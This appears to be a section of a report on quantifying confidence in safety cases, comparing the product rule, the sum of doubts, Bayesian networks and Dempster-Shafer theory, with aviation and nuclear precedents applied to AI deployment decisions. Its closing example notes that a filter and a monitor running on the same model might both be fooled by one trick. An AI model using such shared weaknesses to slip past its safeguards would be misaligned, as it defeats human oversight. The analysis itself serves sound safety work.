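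Jackson and her co-authors propose using Bayesian networks to measure how close a model is to a threshold. In their phishing example, the variables could include the quality of AI-generated attack material and the strength of defences. Where data are scarce, an expert's estimate would count as a number of imaginary observations, depending on how confident the expert was. If an estimate of 30% counted as 10 observations and researchers then saw 20 successes in 40 real cases, the updated figure would be (3 + 20) / (10 + 40) = 46%. This method shows how much weight opinion carries, but it relies on experts to judge their own knowledge accurately. In the ransomware study, experts further from the group's average did not consistently give wider ranges. The correlation between the two varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38.

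Larger networks could represent more of these influences, but the workshop report describes several limits. The conditional probability tables grow quickly, and so does the number of possible correlations between pairs of factors. Five factors form 10 pairs, and the ten in the ransomware model form 45. Most current models assume the factors are independent, although an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Adding the correlations requires estimating them, and the estimates may be too uncertain to improve the model. Standard networks also can't contain loops, so they don't directly represent attackers and defenders responding to each other.

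The workshop participants considered validation one of the least developed parts of the field, because the catastrophes the models describe have not happened. Researchers can check whether a result is stable when the inputs change, but a stable result can still be wrong. Murray and colleagues want to record predictions before studies that compare how well people carry out cyber tasks with and without AI. These studies could test the estimated effect of AI on individual steps of an attack, but not the estimated annual loss.

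## How should the stakes of the decision affect the choice of method?

Simple arithmetic seems suited to a minor product, and a more complex method to a system that could cause a catastrophe. Barrett and colleagues come close to recommending this. They think the product rule and the sum of doubts may be better for low-stakes situations with little information, where a complex method would overcomplicate the analysis and add little. Bayesian networks and Dempster-Shafer theory can represent things these two rules leave out, such as shared causes and ignorance. But Barrett and colleagues say only that the more complex methods may assess confidence better if developers can use the extra flexibility effectively.

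In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), Bloomfield and Rushby wrote that confidence figures are mainly useful for assessing leftover doubts and for less critical systems, where developers trade assurance effort against confidence. Barrett and colleagues' reason is that a number can help the developer of a less critical system know when it can stop work, while for the most critical systems it may be clear anyway that the developer has to do everything it can.

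Graydon and Holloway, who found counterexamples to nine of twelve techniques, are stricter. They conclude that quantitative techniques need more validation before anyone recommends them as even part of the basis for fielding a critical system. They place the burden of proof on the people who propose a technique.

Nobody here argues for releasing a dangerous system because its calculated confidence is high. The disagreement is only about whether a more complex calculation is worth doing at all when the stakes are high. In their 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby choose a method based on the structure of each argument step rather than the stakes. They recommend Bayesian networks for steps with complicated dependencies and see no added value in Dempster-Shafer theory for their approach.

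The stakes can also change while the argument stays the same. In February 2025, Barrett and colleagues placed their cyber example towards the lower end of the scale because of what models could do then. They expected more capable models to need stronger arguments. Models have become far more capable since, so a developer should not assume that a rough figure is still enough for that argument.

### Graded assurance in aircraft software

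Other industries already adjust assurance to the stakes, and they can do so without calculating confidence. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, has levels from A, the most critical, to E, for software whose failure would not affect safety. Every level except E has a list of objectives, such as ensuring at Level A that engineers can verify every low-level requirement. For some objectives, someone other than the author must do the checking, which the standard calls independence. *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance* (Rushby, 2017) gives the number of objectives.

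| Level | Objectives | Objectives that need independence |
|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 33 |
| B | 69 | 21 |
| C | 62 | 8 |
| D | 26 | 5 |

From Level A to Level C, the number of objectives falls by only 13%, but the number that need independence falls by 76%. The standard therefore first relaxes the rules on who does the checking. It removes most of the checks, including all those on low-level requirements, only at Level D.

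Aviation regulations treat Level A as suitable for a failure probability of one in a billion per hour of flight, and Level D for one in a thousand. A developer can claim the figure for a level by meeting that level's objectives, without having to derive it from its own safety argument.

Graded assurance is also one reason to want confidence figures. As Rushby points out, if a Level A case is compelling, a Level D case must be less so, and it would be useful to know how much less. Bloomfield and Rushby require a logically sound argument at every level but accept less evidence or rigour for systems that pose less risk. A confidence figure could help a developer compare possible savings, such as a shorter test campaign and a less independent review. For that purpose, the figures only have to rank the options correctly and show roughly how much they differ in confidence. A figure used to approve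 a dangerous system has to be accurate in absolute terms, which is much harder.

Frontier AI has no such lists, and a confidence figure cannot replace them, because somebody still has to decide how much confidence is enough. But developers could copy the emphasis on independent checking now, without first settling how to calculate confidence.

### What high confidence requires of 132 leaves

The typical safety case in Diemert and Weber's model had 132 leaves. Suppose that the top claim needs all of them. For 95% confidence, the sum of doubts allows an average doubt per leaf of

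0.05 / 132 ≈ 0.0004,

or about 1 in 2,600. For 99.9% confidence, it allows

0.001 / 132 ≈ 0.000008,

or 1 in 132,000. The shutdown argument, with only seven leaves and a target of 95%, already needed about 99.3% confidence in each. An assessor who took five minutes over each leaf would have to work for 11,000 hours, more than five years of full-time work, to judge 132,000 of them. At the error rate required for 99.9%, that assessor would expect to make one mistake in all that time. It is hard to see how anyone could show that their judgement was so reliable.

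A Bayesian network could ease this requirement by showing that the doubts overlap. Even if all 132 leaves could fail only together, each would have to be at least 99.9% certain for the top claim to reach 99.9%, so the network could raise the doubt allowed in each leaf by a factor of 132 at most. No calculation can make up for a necessary leaf that is only 95% certain, such as a claim that executives would withdraw a profitable model. The developer would have to find better evidence or change the system so that safety no longer depends on the executives' decision.

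### The risk if the argument is wrong

As the example of the 1-in-10,000 claim showed, the chance of harm also depends on how dangerous the system is if the claim is wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby give a general formula for this and cite a 2018 report by the International Atomic Energy Agency:

R = P × R₁ + (1 − P) × R₂.

Here P is confidence in the argument, R₁ is the risk if the argument is right, and R₂ is the risk without the argument. Suppose that a developer argues that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is one in a million, that an assessor is 99% confident in the argument, and that the chance would be one in a hundred if the argument failed. The total is

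0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001,

or about one in ten thousand. That is a hundred times the stated risk, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance that the argument is wrong. The next table keeps the stated risk at one in a million and varies the other two inputs.

| Risk if the argument is wrong | 95% confidence | 99% confidence | 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
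| 1 in 100 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 9,900 |
| Certain harm | 1 in 20 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |

Lowering the stated risk to one in a billion would halve the total in the top right corner but barely change the others. Cutting the doubt from 1% to 0.1% has a much larger effect, as does making the same tenfold cut to the risk if the argument is wrong. A developer may find it easier to cut that risk, for example by releasing the model to fewer users or making it quick to withdraw.

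Barrett and colleagues arrive at a similar idea from a problem with monitoring for novel attacks. Judging how much any doubt about the monitoring matters would require assessing attacks that nobody can foresee. They suggest putting more emphasis on resilience. In the formula, resilience lowers R₂ without establishing its value.

### Earlier versions of the same reasoning

Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, considered an expert who believes that a system's probability of failure is below some bound y, but has a doubt x about that claim. They asked what the chance of failure could be in the worst case. If the claim is true, the probability of failure is at most y. If the claim is false, the worst case is that the system is certain to fail. The total is therefore less than

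x + y − xy.

With a doubt of 0.01 and a bound of one in a million, this gives a total of about one in a hundred. To guarantee a total below one in ten thousand, the expert would need more than 99.99% confidence, even if the bound were zero. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, continued this work on what an expert can safely claim.

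The 2007 paper also describes an experiment in which 12 safety experts judged a safety function in a nuclear case study. Three of them gave it a very high failure rate. The group was about 90% confident that the function would fail on fewer than 1 in 100 demands, but the small chance of a much higher failure rate raised the failure probability implied by the group's beliefs to 1 in 100, exactly on the limit.

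Bloomfield and colleagues think this supports a habit among safety assessors, who often claim one level less than the evidence suggests. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station, assessors weakened the reliability claim by a factor of ten because of doubts about how engineers had developed the protection software. Lowering the claim is a simple response to high stakes and needs no network. Bloomfield and colleagues also report a proposal that developers should be "as confident as reasonably practicable", alongside the British rule that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable.

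Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, applied similar reasoning to catastrophes. A calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound, so it is suspect if the chance of a flaw in the argument is much larger than the probability itself. Their test case was the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator that some people feared could destroy the Earth, and they concluded that the risks were larger than the official estimates.

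*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies this argument to courts. It cites physicist Michelangelo Mangano's mention of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ alongside a finding that one in ten articles in two elite journals contained flawed statistical results. Suppose, for illustration, that the collider's safety assessment had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that the chance of disaster if it were flawed was one in a million. The total chance of disaster would be about one in a billion. That is 10³¹ times larger than 10⁻⁴⁰, so the calculated figure contributes practically nothing to the total.

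### Starting with limited use

Aviation has the same difficulty, since nobody can be 99.9999999% sure of a safety argument. Bloomfield and Rushby explain how certification could still make sense. They start with a claim that the system has no faults that could cause a critical failure. If that is true, the system never fails critically, so R₁ is zero and

chance of failure = doubt about the claim × chance that a faulty system fails.

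Early regulators of nuclear protection software in effect assumed that it was faulty and demanded enough testing to show a failure probability below 1 in 1,000. If they had accepted 90% confidence that the software was fault-free, testing to 1 in 100 would have been enough, because 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Aircraft regulators seem to assume that a faulty system will certainly fail. To meet their target of 1 in a billion, confidence that the system is fault-free would have to be 0.999999999, which Bloomfield and Rushby call "completely implausible".

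They therefore look at the chance that an aircraft type completes n flights without a critical failure:

c + (1 − c) × (1 − f)ⁿ,

where c is confidence that there are no critical faults and f is the chance that a faulty system fails on any one flight. The second term shrinks as flights accumulate, but the first does not. With 90% confidence, the chance of surviving any number of flights is at least 90%. Experience then adds to this. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a result by Lorenzo Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo, who made worst-case assumptions about f. If c is above 0.9, a record of failure-free flights supports useful predictions for up to about ten times as many. Regulators can approve a small fleet for six months on the basis of flight tests, and use the record from those six months to support a larger fleet.

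An AI developer could release a model in stages for the same reason, but the record would be weaker evidence because attackers change their methods, while one flight is much like another. The record may also be incomplete, since a model's part in an attack may never be discovered, whereas airlines report their incidents promptly. A substantially updated model would also need a new record.

Even in aviation, the calculation needs a starting confidence above 0.9. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that such a figure may be hard to reach by propagation, and they expect people to make the final decision that a case is good enough by holistic judgement. So for the most critical systems, their procedure depends on the judgement that the calculation was supposed to make more explicit.

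### When a heavier method helps

The extra time a more complex method takes matters little in a high-stakes review that may last months. Estimating its inputs is harder, because a novel AI system may have no record to base them on, and the result can depend heavily on a single guess. In an invented example, two safeguards each have a 5% chance of failing, and part of that chance comes from a shared cause that would defeat both.

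| Chance of a shared failure | Doubt if either safeguard is enough | Doubt if both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0975 |
| 0.001 | 0.0034 | 0.0966 |
| 0.01 | 0.0116 | 0.0884 |
| 0.03 | 0.0304 | 0.0696 |

As in the response-team example, ignoring the shared cause matters much more when either safeguard is enough on its own, because it then understates the doubt by a factor of up to 12. A network is therefore most useful where safety relies on redundancy, whatever the stakes. It may add little to a high-stakes argument made up entirely of necessary steps, but a lot to a much less important system with two backups.

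In the last two rows of the middle column, the doubt is also nearly equal to the chance of a shared failure that the assessor entered. The network shows that the answer depends on this number, but an assessor with no data still has to guess it.

When the stakes are high, an assessor might avoid the guess by using a conservative bound. But with 132 necessary leaves, the sum of doubts gives a lower bound of zero once average confidence in the leaves falls below about 99.2%. A careful case and a careless one would then get the same result, which wouldn't help the decision-maker choose which system to release. Rejecting both would be cautious, but people will soon learn to override a rule that rejects nearly everything.

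Bloomfield and Rushby noticed that such calculations give low confidence in modern aircraft, even though these are very safe. They suggest that generic rules ignore how aircraft control systems work. These systems sample their sensors many times a second, so the next few cycles usually correct a small error, and redundant channels mask many others. An assessor should be slow to assume that an AI system is also safer than the calculation implies, because a model that has given an attacker a working method cannot take it back in the next cycle.

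### Two deployment decisions

The two decisions below are invented. In the low-stakes one, a shop wants to use an AI system to draft replies to customers, which staff will check before sending. The claim is that wrong refund promises will stay below an agreed level. It needs three supports: good results on old emails (0.95), a sideclaim that future emails will be similar (0.9), and proper checking by staff (0.95). The product rule gives 0.81 and the sum of doubts gives 0.80. If the claim is false, the shop expects to lose $5,000 before it notices and switches the system off.

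The shop could pay $3,000 for more testing, but its doubt is at most 0.2, so even removing all doubt would save an expected $1,000 at most. The shop should therefore stop testing. A Bayesian network could move confidence to between 0.80 and 0.90, but that would not change the decision. Dempster-Shafer theory could show whether the doubt about future emails came from missing evidence or from signs that customers' questions were changing, but a sentence in the report could explain that just as well.

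In the high-stakes decision, a developer wants to release a model that could help attackers disable a power grid. A filter blocks dangerous requests, and separate monitoring is meant to catch any user who gets past it. An assessor is 95% confident that each safeguard works, and estimates the yearly risk of a catastrophe at one in a million if at least one works and one in a hundred if both fail. The developer's limit is one in ten thousand.

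| Method | Assumption about the safeguards | Yearly risk | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of doubts | They fail independently | 1 in 38,000 | Yes |
| Maximum rule | The second adds nothing to the first | 1 in 2,000 | No |
| Bayesian network | 1% chance of a shared failure | 1 in 8,500 | No |
| Dempster-Shafer theory | They fail independently, but much is unknown about each | Between 1 in 600 and 1 in 500,000 | Unclear |

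Arithmetic shows that the decision depends on whether the safeguards are independent. The network shows how independent they have to be: the release is within the limit only if the chance of a shared failure is below about 0.8%. It also prompts the developer to look for possible shared causes of failure. If the filter and the monitoring run on the same model, one trick might fool both. The developer could then move the monitoring to a different model before relying on it.

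The Dempster-Shafer result uses different inputs because the 95% may include a lot of guesswork. Suppose the evidence alone justifies a belief of 0.6 in each safeguard and a disbelief of 0.01, leaving 0.39 assigned to neither. The wide range then shows that the evidence does not settle the matter, and that missing evidence is a much larger problem than evidence against the safeguards. The range does not determine what the developer should do in the meantime, and the calculation still assumes independence.

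All four results also assume a one-in-a-hundred risk if both safeguards fail, and the developer may have no data to support that figure. If the risk were one in ten, even two fully independent safeguards would leave a yearly risk of about 1 in 4,000, well over the limit.
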